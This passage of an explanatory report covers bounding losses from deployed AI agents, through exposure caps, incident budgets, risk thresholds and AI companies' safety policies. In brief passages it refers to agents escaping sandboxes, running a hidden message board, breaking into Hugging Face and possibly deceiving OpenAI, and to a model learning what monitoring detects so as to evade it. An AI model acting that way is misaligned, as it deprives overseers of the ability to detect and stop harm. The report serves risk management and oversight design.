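Missed episodes account for $288,000 of this. Halving the miss rate would save the retailer about $144,000, compared with $1,800 for a faster off switch that halved the time to stop.

The average episode costs $291,600, but nine in ten cost $4,000 and the tenth costs $2.88 million. If the agent goes wrong once in 200 days, the retailer would lose about $530,000 a year on average, but it might go five years without a missed episode and then lose more than five times that amount in one month. The average is useful to a company that can survive a $2.88 million loss.

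The audit figure is conservative, because an episode that starts at a random point in the month lasts only 360 hours on average before the audit. Using 360 roughly halves the expected loss, to $148,000. Using a single recoverable share understates the loss, because customers will have spent much of the money by the end of a month. If the retailer recovers 80% from episodes it catches but only 30% from those it misses, the expected loss rises to about $1 million.

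Multiplying averages can also understate the damage if more severe episodes last longer. Suppose half of the caught episodes do $5,000 of damage an hour and last 30 minutes, while the other half do $35,000 an hour and last 90 minutes. The averages are still $20,000 an hour and one hour, which multiply to $20,000, but the average gross damage is $27,500. Severe episodes might well take longer to stop, for example because they slow down the systems that staff need. An operator with records of individual drills should calculate the damage in each one before averaging.

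### Adding an exposure cap

Now suppose an exposure cap stops the agent's refunds once gross damage reaches $200,000. A caught episode does only $20,000 of gross damage, so the cap doesn't affect it. A missed episode does $200,000 instead of $14.4 million.

0.2 × (0.9 × $20,000 + 0.1 × $200,000) = $7,600

The cap reduces the expected loss by 97%. It also limits the worst-case loss to $200,000, even if monitoring fails and the retailer recovers nothing.

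The inputs are uncertain, so the retailer should check how the result changes when each one varies. The table changes one input at a time. Its highest miss rate, 26%, is the highest rate still plausible after ten successful drills in a row.

| Input | Range | Expected loss without a cap | Expected loss with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recoverable share (*r*) | 90% to 50% | $146,000 to $729,000 | $3,800 to $19,000 |
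| Damage per hour (*d*) | $10,000 to $40,000 | $146,000 to $583,000 | $5,800 to $11,200 |
| Miss rate (*m*) | 1% to 26% | $33,000 to $752,000 | $4,400 to $13,400 |
| Time to stop (*t*) | 15 minutes to 4 hours | $289,000 to $302,000 | $4,900 to $18,400 |
| Time until the audit (*a*) | 1 day to 90 days | $13,000 to $868,000 | $7,600 throughout |
| Immediate loss (*s*) | $0 to $50,000 | $292,000 to $342,000 | $7,600 to $57,600 |

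Without a cap, the time until the audit matters most. A retailer that compared refunds with warehouse records every day would cut the expected loss to $13,000 without improving its monitoring. With the cap, the audit no longer affects the result, because a missed episode reaches $200,000 within ten hours. Halving either the time to stop or the miss rate then saves $1,800. Any immediate losses become the largest item, because a cap on refunds doesn't cover them.

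Without a cap, the expected loss is about $500 if the first five inputs all take their most favourable values and $11.3 million if they all take their least favourable. With the cap, it ranges from $450 to $85,000. A retailer that knows little about its backstops therefore benefits most from a cap, because the cap works without good estimates of the other inputs.

However, the cap must not reset by itself. If it allowed $200,000 of false refunds every day, a missed episode could cost $6 million in a month, and the expected loss would be about $124,000. A person should have to review the refunds before the agent can start again. The review would also reveal the episode.

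The payment service can't distinguish false refunds from valid ones, so the cap has to apply to the total. Valid refunds also count toward the cap, which makes it stricter on false ones. If customers are owed $120,000 in valid refunds, the agent can issue at most $80,000 in false ones before it stops. But a busy week after Christmas could also stop the agent, and staff who have to raise the cap every January may get used to raising it.

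Finally, the cap can fail. If it fails once in 100 episodes, the expected loss rises from $7,600 to about $10,400, which is tolerable. But the worst case returns to $14.4 million, so the $200,000 figure is only as reliable as the tests of the cap.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The refund agent's time to stop hardly affects its expected loss without a cap, because the agent does damage slowly and its monitoring misses some episodes for a month. The American stockbroker Knight Capital had the opposite problem in 2012. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US securities regulator, the SEC, describes the case in detail. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

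Knight used an automated router to send orders to stock exchanges. In late July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of its eight servers and missed the last one, which still had a trading function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. On 1 August, customers' orders activated the old function. It could no longer detect when an order was complete, so it kept trading. While handling 212 customer orders, the router made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in stocks it had bought and $3.15 billion in stocks it had sold short (sold without owning). Knight eventually lost more than $460 million on these positions, or over $10 million for each minute of trading.

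Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the old function, but nobody had set these up as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When trading began, senior staff saw a large volume of positions building up. They had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so the technology team looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers then activated the old function too, and the losses grew faster.

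Only an automatic limit could have kept Knight's loss small. At the average rate, Knight would have lost about $50 million even if it had disconnected the router after five minutes, and somebody would have had to give that order on partial information in the first minutes of a trading day.

Knight already had a limit of this kind, a $2 million maximum on the account where the unwanted positions were accumulating. The positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so they would have passed the limit in less than a second. But Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. The monitoring tool didn't display the limit, so whoever was watching had to remember it. The tool also fell behind when trading was heavy.

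Limiting positions does not strictly limit losses, because the price of a stock sold short can keep rising. Still, Knight lost about 7% of the value of its positions, and at that rate the loss on $2 million would have been $140,000. An enforced limit might also sometimes have stopped legitimate trading, since the account held positions from several sources.

An SEC rule adopted in 2010 already required brokers with direct market access to cap their exposure by blocking orders that would exceed preset capital limits. The rule also requires the chief executive to certify every year that the controls comply. Knight's chief executive signed a certificate, but the company's reviews had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. The reviews did not cover what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned.

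Some of Knight's existing controls could not have helped. Limits on certain trading groups counted completed trades but not orders still waiting. The retailer would make a similar mistake if it counted refunds only when the bank paid them, because hundreds more could be in the queue by then. Knight's limit on order prices didn't apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, such as the 212. One trading group had an automatic shutdown for some of its strategies, so the company knew how to build one.

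Nine months earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk accidentally used test data in live trading. It fixed that system without checking whether other systems could make erroneous trades for different reasons. One extreme incident can't show how often software acts too fast for the people monitoring it. But a developer can use the incident to check a safety case, by multiplying the agent's maximum damage per minute by the longest time people took to decide in a drill. If the result is unacceptable, faster alerts won't be enough and the deployment needs a cap on the damage the agent can do.

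### Which bound the evidence supports

A safety case can claim a worst-case bound, an expected-loss bound or no bound, depending on the evidence.

| Bound | Evidence it requires | Example for the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Tests of a cap that something outside the model enforces and that counts the harm in question | At most $200,000 in false refunds per episode |
| Expected loss | Measurements of each input, and reason to think that rare, huge losses don't dominate the average | About $7,600 per episode with the cap |
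| No credible bound | None would be enough while a single act could be catastrophic and nothing outside the model prevents it | An agent that can publish every customer's payment details |

In the last case the problem is *s*, which the formula adds as a separate term, so better monitoring, faster shutdown and better repair leave it unchanged. If one episode in 10,000 caused an immediate loss of $1 billion, that would add $100,000 to the expected loss of every episode. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is no higher than this would take about 30,000 episodes without such a loss. No operator should want to run that many episodes to find out, so the developer would do better to remove the agent's access to the payment details. The other bounds may then apply again.

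Rare, huge losses can also make an average useless even when no single act is catastrophic on its own. Suppose losses follow a heavy-tailed distribution in which the smallest loss is $1,000 and the share of episodes that reach a given size falls by a factor of about 12.6 for every tenfold increase in that size. Half of the episodes cost less than $1,900, but the average is $11,000. The worst 1 in 1,000 cost at least $534,000 each and account for 53% of that average.

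An operator with records of 100 episodes has a 90% chance of having seen none of these. Its recorded average will then be about $5,100, less than half the true figure, and nothing in the records will indicate that anything is missing. If the share fell only by a factor of ten for each tenfold increase, the true average would not be finite, and the recorded average would tend to keep rising for as long as the operator kept records.

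A cap solves this problem for the losses it covers. With a cap of $200,000 on each episode, the true average would be about $5,100, and the worst 1 in 1,000 episodes would contribute only 4% of it. The operator's records would then be a fair guide to the average. Without a cap, the operator should report the chance of losing more than a stated amount, such as a 10% chance of losing more than $2 million, and admit how little it knows about larger losses.

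A cap on money doesn't limit other harms. The retailer's agent could reveal customers' addresses, promise things the retailer can't deliver or refuse valid refunds, all without spending any money. Knight's trading also changed the prices other investors paid. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. Even a strict limit on Knight's own losses would have protected those investors only indirectly, by ending the trading sooner.

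The retailer can cap some of these harms with a different kind of limit, such as allowing the agent to access only 50 customer records an hour. This bounds how many people a leak can affect in an hour, but not how badly it affects each of them. For someone hiding from a violent former partner, one leaked address could be catastrophic. The safety case should therefore give a separate bound for each kind of harm and identify any harm that has no bound.

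### What quantitative risk models put numbers on

Researchers have begun to estimate losses from AI in a similar way. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, such as phishing and ransomware. For each kind, they estimated the expected annual damage by multiplying the number of attackers, the attacks each makes per year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage from a successful attack. They did this both for attackers without AI and for attackers using AI of a given ability.

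The figures without AI came from threat reports and past cases, and an expert reviewed each risk model. To estimate the effect of AI, Murray and colleagues asked experts to imagine a system that could solve a particular task from a standard cybersecurity test, and to estimate how much it would help an attacker. They approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to make about 50 estimates for a single risk model. Because this was so slow, the team used human estimates for only one kind of attack, ransomware against small companies. For the other eight, it asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five experts with different backgrounds. The team then drew thousands of random combinations from the estimates to produce a range of possible losses.

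In the models, the AI systems of late 2025 increased expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, but the simulated experts are a weak basis for the exact figures. In the one scenario where both groups gave estimates, their probabilities differed by only 6% on average, but the simulated experts' figures for quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack were up to 70% lower. These differences compound when the estimates are multiplied, so the two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. The apparent fall in risk in the other two scenarios was partly an artefact, because the simulated experts sometimes gave narrower ranges than the original data, which removed the largest losses from the average.

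Murray and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems and advise against using the numbers for decisions yet. They also warn that damage per attack probably has a heavy tail, which experts find hard to judge, and that decision-makers may prefer the probability of exceeding a given loss to an average loss. Their main argument for publishing the numbers is that other experts can see where they disagree. This is a good reason to write out a formula even when its inputs are poor. A reviewer who thinks the retailer's miss rate is 26% instead of 10% can change that figure and recalculate.

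*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes five levels of analysis. The simplest identifies only the worst case. The most sophisticated gives a family of curves showing the probability of each level of harm and the analyst's confidence in that probability. The retailer could roughly approximate these curves by recalculating its losses with every combination of inputs in the table. But more detail doesn't make the inputs more accurate, and experts tend to overestimate the risk of the kinds of failure they have recently read about.

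These attack models also depend on years of data about human criminals. No such data exist for loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably check, reverse or stop what an AI system does. This is partly why Carlucci and colleagues chose hazard analysis instead. They add that nobody agrees on how to divide a loss of control into steps, and that tests of whether a model is inclined to misbehave are still immature. Their objection also applies to the refund formula if the agent is trying to avoid detection. The formula can treat *m* as a stable rate for ordinary faults, but a model that learned what the monitoring detects could change *m*.

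### What insurers' limits show

Insurers have a financial reason to get these numbers right. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It lists several policies that expressly cover AI, including one from Armilla, which raised its limit to $25 million in January 2026, and one from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) with a limit of $50 million.

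These limits cap what an insurer pays, so they don't show how large a loss could be. If an agent does $80 million of damage under a $50 million policy, the company or its victims bear the other $30 million. Leung and colleagues list a bounded maximum loss among the conditions for insuring a risk, and judge that false statements by AI meet this condition because a contract or claim limit bounds the loss. Such a limit protects the insurer, but a safety case has to bound the harm itself. The policy can only help show that there will be money for compensation.

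The amount available for one mistake can be smaller still, because limits per claim are far below a policy's total limit. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) makes this point and concludes that the economy is largely uninsured against catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Some insurers have also begun to exclude AI. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard wording from the data company Verisk that excludes generative AI from general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley filed a broader exclusion.

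Leung and colleagues found insurers' public positions on 461 combinations of threat and product. Insurers claimed to cover 53% of these and excluded 20%, and their position on the rest was ambiguous. The researchers took much of this from marketing material, and note that policy wording would probably show much less cover.

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, argue that most of the risk from AI agents falls under older policies that never mention AI, so insurers haven't priced it. Insurers usually improve their prices as claims accumulate, but Trout and colleagues doubt that this will work for agents, because the length of task an agent can complete doubles about every four months and old claims soon stop being a guide to new ones. They propose using tests of an agent's performance to set premiums, as a partial substitute for years of claims. Like old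 claims, the retailer's measured miss rate goes out of date as agents improve.

They think insurers could offer limits in the billions by 2030 if the industry cooperates on standards and shares incident data. The lead author works for AIUC, which sells such insurance and its accompanying standard, so this forecast deserves some caution. They don't expect ordinary insurance to cover the most extreme risks, such as the collapse of critical infrastructure. For those they suggest government support, bonds that pay out after a catastrophe, or a fund that AI developers own jointly.

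Insurers also face the problem that many customers use the same few models. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models for over 80% of deployments. An insurer with 1,000 policies, each capped at $25 million, could in principle lose $25 billion from one fault in a shared model. Leung and colleagues found no public product that covers losses accumulating across insurers' customers in this way.

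### A formal bound from calibrated oversight

Another line of research tries to guarantee an average loss without estimating the inputs at all. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, propose a controller that makes an agent more cautious after each loss and slightly less cautious after each decision without one. At its most cautious setting, the agent always takes a safe default action. The operator chooses a target average loss, α (alpha), on a scale from 0 to 1. After *T* decisions, the average loss is at most:

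α + (*N* + *D* + 1)/*T*

Here *N* is the number of controller steps from the starting level of caution to the safest setting, and *D* is the most decisions that can pass before a loss becomes known. The extra term shrinks as the agent makes more decisions. The result holds even if an adversary chooses the situations the agent meets, which is a stronger guarantee than any series of drills can provide. Like the low-stakes bound, the result limits an average.

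The bound depends on finding losses promptly. Suppose the retailer's agent makes 300 decisions an hour, the target is 1% and *N* is 50. If losses are found only in a monthly audit, *D* is 216,000, and the guaranteed average is still about 23% after a million decisions. With a daily audit, it is 1.7%. Switching from monthly to daily audits also cut the expected loss in the original formula by 95%.

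The bound also requires the controller to learn about every loss eventually. Overman and Bayati allow for random errors that cancel out, but missed losses don't cancel out, because they all make the agent seem safer than it is. If the audit misses a random tenth of the losses, the true average settles at up to 1.1% instead of 1%. If it misses every leak, the controller never becomes more cautious in response to leaks, and the bound doesn't cover them.

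The safe default must cause no loss. For the retailer, it might be to pass the request to a person, which is nearly harmless if somebody answers by morning. Refusing the refund wouldn't qualify. Caution also makes the agent less useful. In a test on 300 programming tasks with a 5% target, harmful code got through in 5.0% of tasks, but the agent solved only 14% of the tasks, compared with 29% without the controller. In a text-based game, the rate after 100 steps was 6.2% against the same target, probably because the extra term was still too large.

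Finally, every loss has to fit on a scale from 0 to 1, so the operator must know the largest loss that one decision can cause. If that is a $60 refund, a 1% target allows an average loss of 60 cents per decision. If it is $1 million, the same target allows an average of $10,000, and the guarantee would still hold if one in every 100 decisions lost $1 million. Overman and Bayati accept that their method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes. An operator therefore needs to enforce a cap on the loss from each decision before using it.

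## Setting and running an incident budget

A loss bound limits the loss from one incident, but a deployment may have many. The retailer still has to decide how many incidents it will accept in a year and what it will do as they add up. An incident budget sets out both decisions before anyone has a reason to relax them.

### How software teams use error budgets

*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) sets out the rules for an imaginary game service at Google. The service has a budget of 1,000 failed requests per million over four weeks. Once it exceeds that budget, the team may release only fixes for security problems and the most urgent faults. Any single incident that uses more than 20% of the budget requires an investigation and at least one urgent repair. If people disagree about the count, the chief technology officer decides.

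The budget is meant to settle an ongoing disagreement between developers, who want to release new features, and reliability engineers, who want fewer changes. Google explains that when the budget is nearly used up, developers themselves ask for more testing because they don't want to lose their launch. This works only if the reliability engineers have the authority to stop a release.

Google Cloud (2018) treats a complete freeze as a last resort and suggests that teams first agree to shift some of their time from features to reliability. In a related Google Cloud post, automated alerts first warn the reliability engineers, who call in the developers if they need help. The engineers block releases only if the 30-day budget runs out and nobody has found the cause.

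A release freeze helps Google because changes cause roughly 70% of its outages, according to Thurgood. It would help the retailer much less. An agent that has begun issuing false refunds will keep issuing them during a freeze, so the retailer's budget has to reduce what the agent can do.

### When other people bear the loss

A user whose request fails can usually try again, but Google treats worse failures differently. If a contacts app showed one user's private contacts to another, Google would take the whole service down while it fixed the problem, even though a missing profile picture might add just as many errors to the count.

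Some ordinary rules for error budgets are hard to defend when incidents harm outsiders. Google lets a team loosen its target if it is having trouble launching features. An operator that did this with an agent would be allowing itself to harm more customers so that it could launch features sooner. Thurgood lets a team keep working on features if a company-wide network problem caused the outage. But a leak harms the customer just as much when a supplier caused it, so the retailer should still count it against the budget.

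A total also doesn't show how losses are divided among customers. A loss of $100,000 spread evenly over 50,000 customers is $2 each, but the same loss could ruin a single customer. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reviewed the limits set by regulators of dangerous industries and found that they often set one for the risk to any individual and another for accidents that kill several people. The retailer could likewise add a limit on what any one customer may lose.

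*Beyond Code Generation* (2026) calls an agent's autonomy a "budgeted privilege" and proposes choosing the plan *p* that maximises:

E(*V*) − λ*C* − μE(*L*) − ν*H*

Here E(*V*) is the expected value of the work, *C* its cost in money and computing, E(*L*) the expected loss from failures and *H* the human attention it needs. The Greek letters are weights. Including *H* is useful because every incident takes up reviewers' time. But if μ is 1, a plan that earns the retailer $500,000 and costs its customers $400,000 can still score well. Harm to outsiders should have a separate limit that extra profit can't offset.

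### From a yearly limit to a number of incidents

The retailer first needs to decide how much loss it will tolerate. Koessler and colleagues found that regulators set such limits by looking at risks people already accept, copying other industries or weighing costs against benefits. The retailer can also use what its staff lost through mistaken refunds before it had an agent as a baseline. Suppose it settles on $100,000 a year.

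With the $200,000 exposure cap, an average incident costs $7,600, so the limit allows 13 incidents. But a single incident could cost $200,000 if the retailer recovered nothing, and the limit allows no incidents of that size.

Thirteen incidents are too many even for a retailer that is willing to plan around average losses. An incident costs $4,000 if monitoring catches it and $40,000 if monitoring misses it, and monitoring misses one in ten. There is a 38% chance that it misses at least two of the 13, which would bring the total to at least $124,000. If the retailer allowed only seven incidents, the chance of spending more than $100,000 would be under 3%, provided that it still recovered 80% of the money.

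Lowering the cap works better.

| Cap per incident | Average loss per incident | Incidents allowed on average | Incidents allowed in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $7,600 | 13 | 0 |
| $10,000 | $2,000 | 50 | 10 |

At $20,000 an hour, every incident reaches the lower cap within 30 minutes, so it makes no difference whether monitoring catches it. But valid refunds also count toward the cap, so a retailer that owes its customers $40,000 a day in refunds will have to review them and restart the agent about four times a day.

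The average is good enough for small, frequent losses that the retailer bears itself and could absorb in a bad year. The retailer should use the worst case for a loss that could bankrupt it or that falls on people who never agreed to the risk. If the agent wrongly refuses a customer's $15 refund and the retailer later finds the mistake and pays, the loss becomes the retailer's own, so it can use the average. The retailer can't take on the harm from a leaked address in this way, so it should budget for the worst case.

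The allowance of 13 incidents is a limit, not a forecast. The agent is estimated to go wrong about 1.8 times a year, and if that is right, the chance of five or more incidents in a year is under 4%. A fifth incident in a year would therefore be good evidence that the estimate is wrong, and the retailer should investigate then, long before it has used its allowance.

A company with several agents has to divide its limit among them, because ten agents with limits of $100,000 each could lose $1 million in total. US rocket launch regulators dealt with a similar problem. They used to allow a risk of 30 in a million from each of three hazards (debris, toxic gas and blast), but later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, according to Koessler and colleagues.

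### Severity bands and near misses

*Agent Evals Need Incident Budgets, Not Just Accuracy* sorts incidents into four bands. The most severe covers unauthorised actions that are irreversible or external. The next three cover reversible wrong actions, tasks that fail safely, and inefficiencies such as repeated calls. The post gives no numbers for the lower bands, so the retailer would have to choose its own, perhaps as follows.

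| Kind of event | Example | Allowance over 12 months | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible harm to an outsider | The agent shows a customer somebody else's order history | None | The agent loses access to customer records at once |
| Financial loss | False refunds | $100,000 in total and $10,000 per incident | The retailer restricts refunds in stages |
| Harm that staff can fully repair | Staff restore a wrong email address before anybody uses it | 12 | After the twelfth, a person confirms every change of address |
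| Near miss | Staff cancel every false refund before the money leaves | No limit | Staff investigate each one |

A retailer that sets its incident budget for leaks at zero commits itself to act after the first leak, but the budget doesn't prevent that leak. Limiting how many records its AI agent can open in an hour keeps the first leak small.

A near miss is an event that could have done harm but didn't. Near misses are more common than serious incidents, so they provide evidence sooner. When OpenAI's staff found the agents' message board in June 2026, the agents had apparently harmed nobody, so a budget that counted only harm would have recorded nothing. If every near miss required a written explanation before work resumed, somebody would have had to explain why it was safe to continue.

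The retailer shouldn't count near misses against the same budget as losses. If reporting a cancelled refund could get the agent switched off, staff would have a reason not to report it. But three near misses with the same cause should lead to the same repair as an incident.

An operator with few near misses of its own can study those of others. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the AI Incident Database has collected more than 1,200 harmful events and near misses since November 2020. The database is useful for finding drill scenarios, but not for estimating failure rates.

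### Deciding in advance what happens as the budget is spent

The retailer could adopt these rules for refunds:

1. After $50,000 of losses, the agent gets no new permissions and no new model, except to repair a fault.
2. After $75,000, the retailer halves the cap to $5,000 and has a person approve any refund above $50.
3. When less than $5,000 remains, the agent stops issuing refunds and only answers questions.

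The rules work best if staff charge each incident to the budget at its full amount, credit back whatever they recover, and check before every restart that the remaining budget covers one more incident at the full cap. The retailer can then have many more than ten incidents if it keeps recovering 80% of the money, but refunds can't cost it more than $100,000. That guarantee requires the cap to hold and staff to find every false refund in their review of the agent's work before each restart.

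The budget should cover the past 12 months rather than the calendar year. Otherwise an agent that stopped in December could start again on 1 January with a full budget and the same fault. Even under a rolling period, a permission shouldn't be restored just because time has passed. Somebody should first fix the cause and repeat the drill that would have exposed it.

The rules also need an owner who can apply them without asking the people who want the agent back. Organizations have little established practice to copy. *The CASE Framework* scored 35 public deployments of agents on how mature their governance was and placed all of them in the lowest of its five bands.

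### How the count can mislead

An incident budget can include only the incidents that somebody has found. *Evaluation Blindness* lists ten examples from its collection of AI failures and classes five as silent, meaning that nothing alerted the operator. These five took between 7 and 120 days to detect, and the slowest to be found was a system giving out-of-date guidance on banking rules. If a budget covers only the past four weeks, an incident that ended a month before its discovery already falls outside that period. The operator should therefore count each incident as of the day somebody finds it.

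Weaker monitoring also makes it look as if less of the budget has been used. If an agent has ten incidents in a year, a monitor that misses one in ten will record nine, and one that misses half will record five. An operator could avoid a restriction by neglecting its alarms. To prevent this, the budget should specify the minimum share of staged incidents that the monitoring must catch. If it catches less, the agent should work under the same restrictions as if the budget were used up.

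People can keep incidents out of the count too. An engineer may not report one because it could delay a colleague's launch, and a manager can record a leak as a near miss. Google partly avoids the problem because its monitoring system measures failures automatically, and Thurgood states that the policy is not a punishment. Someone still has to judge severity, and that person should have no stake in the launch. Aviation makes it safer to report mistakes. US pilots who report an accidental violation within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty from the regulator. The retailer could also compare its records with customers' complaints, which its staff can't suppress as easily.

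After a change of model or permissions, the budget may still look mostly unspent even though the old record has become less informative. The retailer should carry past losses forward, because resetting the record would let a developer erase a bad year by releasing an update. But the retailer should stop treating earlier months with few incidents as evidence of safety. The new model can start with a lower cap, which the retailer can raise if the model builds a good record of its own.

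Years without incidents are weak evidence that risk is low. An agent that goes wrong 1.8 times a year on average has about a one in six chance of a year without incidents. If a disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year, 98% of years will pass without one. By the rule of three, it would take about 300 years without a disaster, under constant conditions, to show that the rate is below one per century.

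### Limits on estimated risk

For rare disasters, an operator has to limit the estimated risk rather than count past events. Koessler and colleagues call such a limit a risk threshold and define it by the likelihood and severity of harm. Aviation, for example, has a target of less than one critical failure in a billion hours. Britain's nuclear regulator considers a plant's annual risk of killing a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between such limits, companies in many industries must keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

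Koessler and colleagues think AI companies should set thresholds too. A company that sets its limit in advance can't so easily decide later that whatever risk it found is acceptable. It can also compare different dangers in the same units, such as expected deaths, and spend its safety budget where that does the most good. A threshold limits the harm without prescribing the safeguards, so it doesn't tie companies to methods that may soon be out of date.

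The main objection is that nobody can estimate the risks of advanced AI reliably. There are few past incidents to learn from, the most worrying events are rare, and companies and governments each hold information that the other lacks. A strict threshold would also tempt companies to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates or require outside assessors, and that separate assessors estimate each step of a scenario. A general-purpose model also has countless uses, and its developer can't be responsible for all of them, so a regulator would have to decide which harms count.

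People also disagree about how much risk is acceptable. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the limits on yearly probability in different industries and countries range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. Koessler and colleagues reply that companies already decide how much risk to accept whenever they release a model, without stating it.

They conclude that thresholds should inform decisions about advanced AI but not determine them until the estimates improve. For now, they think companies should mainly use these thresholds to set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability (for example, at helping to make a biological weapon) that trigger extra safeguards. This is reasonable, but it gives up the main advantage of a budget, which is that nobody has to argue about the consequence once the limit is reached. They also suggest that crossing a threshold could automatically oblige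 the company to notify its board or a regulator, who could then decide whether to stop the work. That would preserve some of the advantage.

The objection about estimates is much weaker for the retailer, which can measure most of its inputs and so has no good reason to avoid setting a number.

### Whether current safety policies state numerical limits

Several AI companies publish policies on when a model would be too dangerous to develop or release. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared 12 of them and found that nine contained conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development.

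None of the 12 companies' policies stated a limit on risk in the sense that Koessler and colleagues propose. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the same companies' policies and found none that combined the severity of a harm with its probability. Some did put a number on severity. For example, xAI's policy referred to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. METR adds that xAI and Magic, a company that develops coding models, rely heavily on numerical test scores, but a limit on those scores doesn't specify how much loss is acceptable.

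OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, also doesn't state what probability of harm OpenAI would accept. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and says it considers both the scale and the probability of harm. Without a stated probability, an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI has exceeded its limit.

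OpenAI promises to record the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk would no longer hold. It could write some of these as incident budgets, for example by committing to suspend a type of training run after two sandbox escapes within six months. It could set such a budget without estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

### What makes a budget binding

A company can remove a limit it has set for itself. In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. It dropped this pledge in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026 (described in GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

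Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers will set the pace and the world may be less safe. That may be true, but the pledge was most valuable when it would be hard to keep, and competition is the most likely reason it would be. According to Zvi, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and some concluded that no AI company's safety promises are worth anything.

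The change was less abrupt than it looked. Stelling and colleagues had already found a clause in the earlier policy that let Anthropic consider lowering its safeguards if another developer reached the same dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection. A reviewer should look for such exceptions in any budget, because they show when the operator expects to stop following it.

Anthropic has also revised the policy often. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions since 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Some revisions added oversight. Anthropic says that since 29 April its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest in the company's governance, has been able to request outside reviews of the company's Risk Reports and has had to approve the reviewers. Frequent revision is sensible when the technology changes this fast, but a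 budget needs protection from the people spending it. The retailer could delay any increase in the limit until the next period and require approval from someone outside the team that runs the agent.

Laws can make it harder to hide incidents. California's SB 53 has required developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the state since January 2026. They have 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will set a 72-hour deadline. In the EU, the code of practice for general-purpose models gives developers 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, with the shortest deadline for serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

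These duties create a record that the company can't quietly erase, but they don't limit how many incidents it may have. They also leave out most of the events an operator would want to count. The California law focuses on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so a thousand false refunds would not qualify. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so whether even that counts might depend on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe. The deadlines start when the company learns of an incident, so a developer that monitors poorly has less to report.

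SB 53 also requires large developers to publish their safety policies and follow them. Stelling and colleagues note that violations can be fined up to $1 million, although it's unclear what counts as a violation. The fine is small for a company with billions in revenue, and it may discourage developers from making precise promises. A third sandbox escape clearly breaks a promise to have no more than two a year, but a developer that promised to act "as appropriate" can nearly always claim to have done so.

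Illinois law provides for outside audits, which could address the problems that reporting duties leave unsolved. An auditor with access to the original logs could stage incidents to see whether the company counts them, check how staff assigned the severity bands, and compare the date a limit was reached with the date the company acted. An auditor who read only the company's policy and its summary of incidents could not make these checks. Few companies had much internal checking either, and seven of the 12 policies that Stelling and colleagues examined scored zero on internal audit.

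The retailer can bind itself to its budget without waiting for a law. Google's chapter on error budgets describes business services whose customer contracts set a reliability target and a penalty for missing it, while a stricter internal target gives early warning. The retailer could promise a fixed payment to every customer whose account the agent wrongly changes, and restrict the agent well before those payments reach their limit. If the retailer later relaxed the budget, it would still owe the payments under contracts it had already signed.
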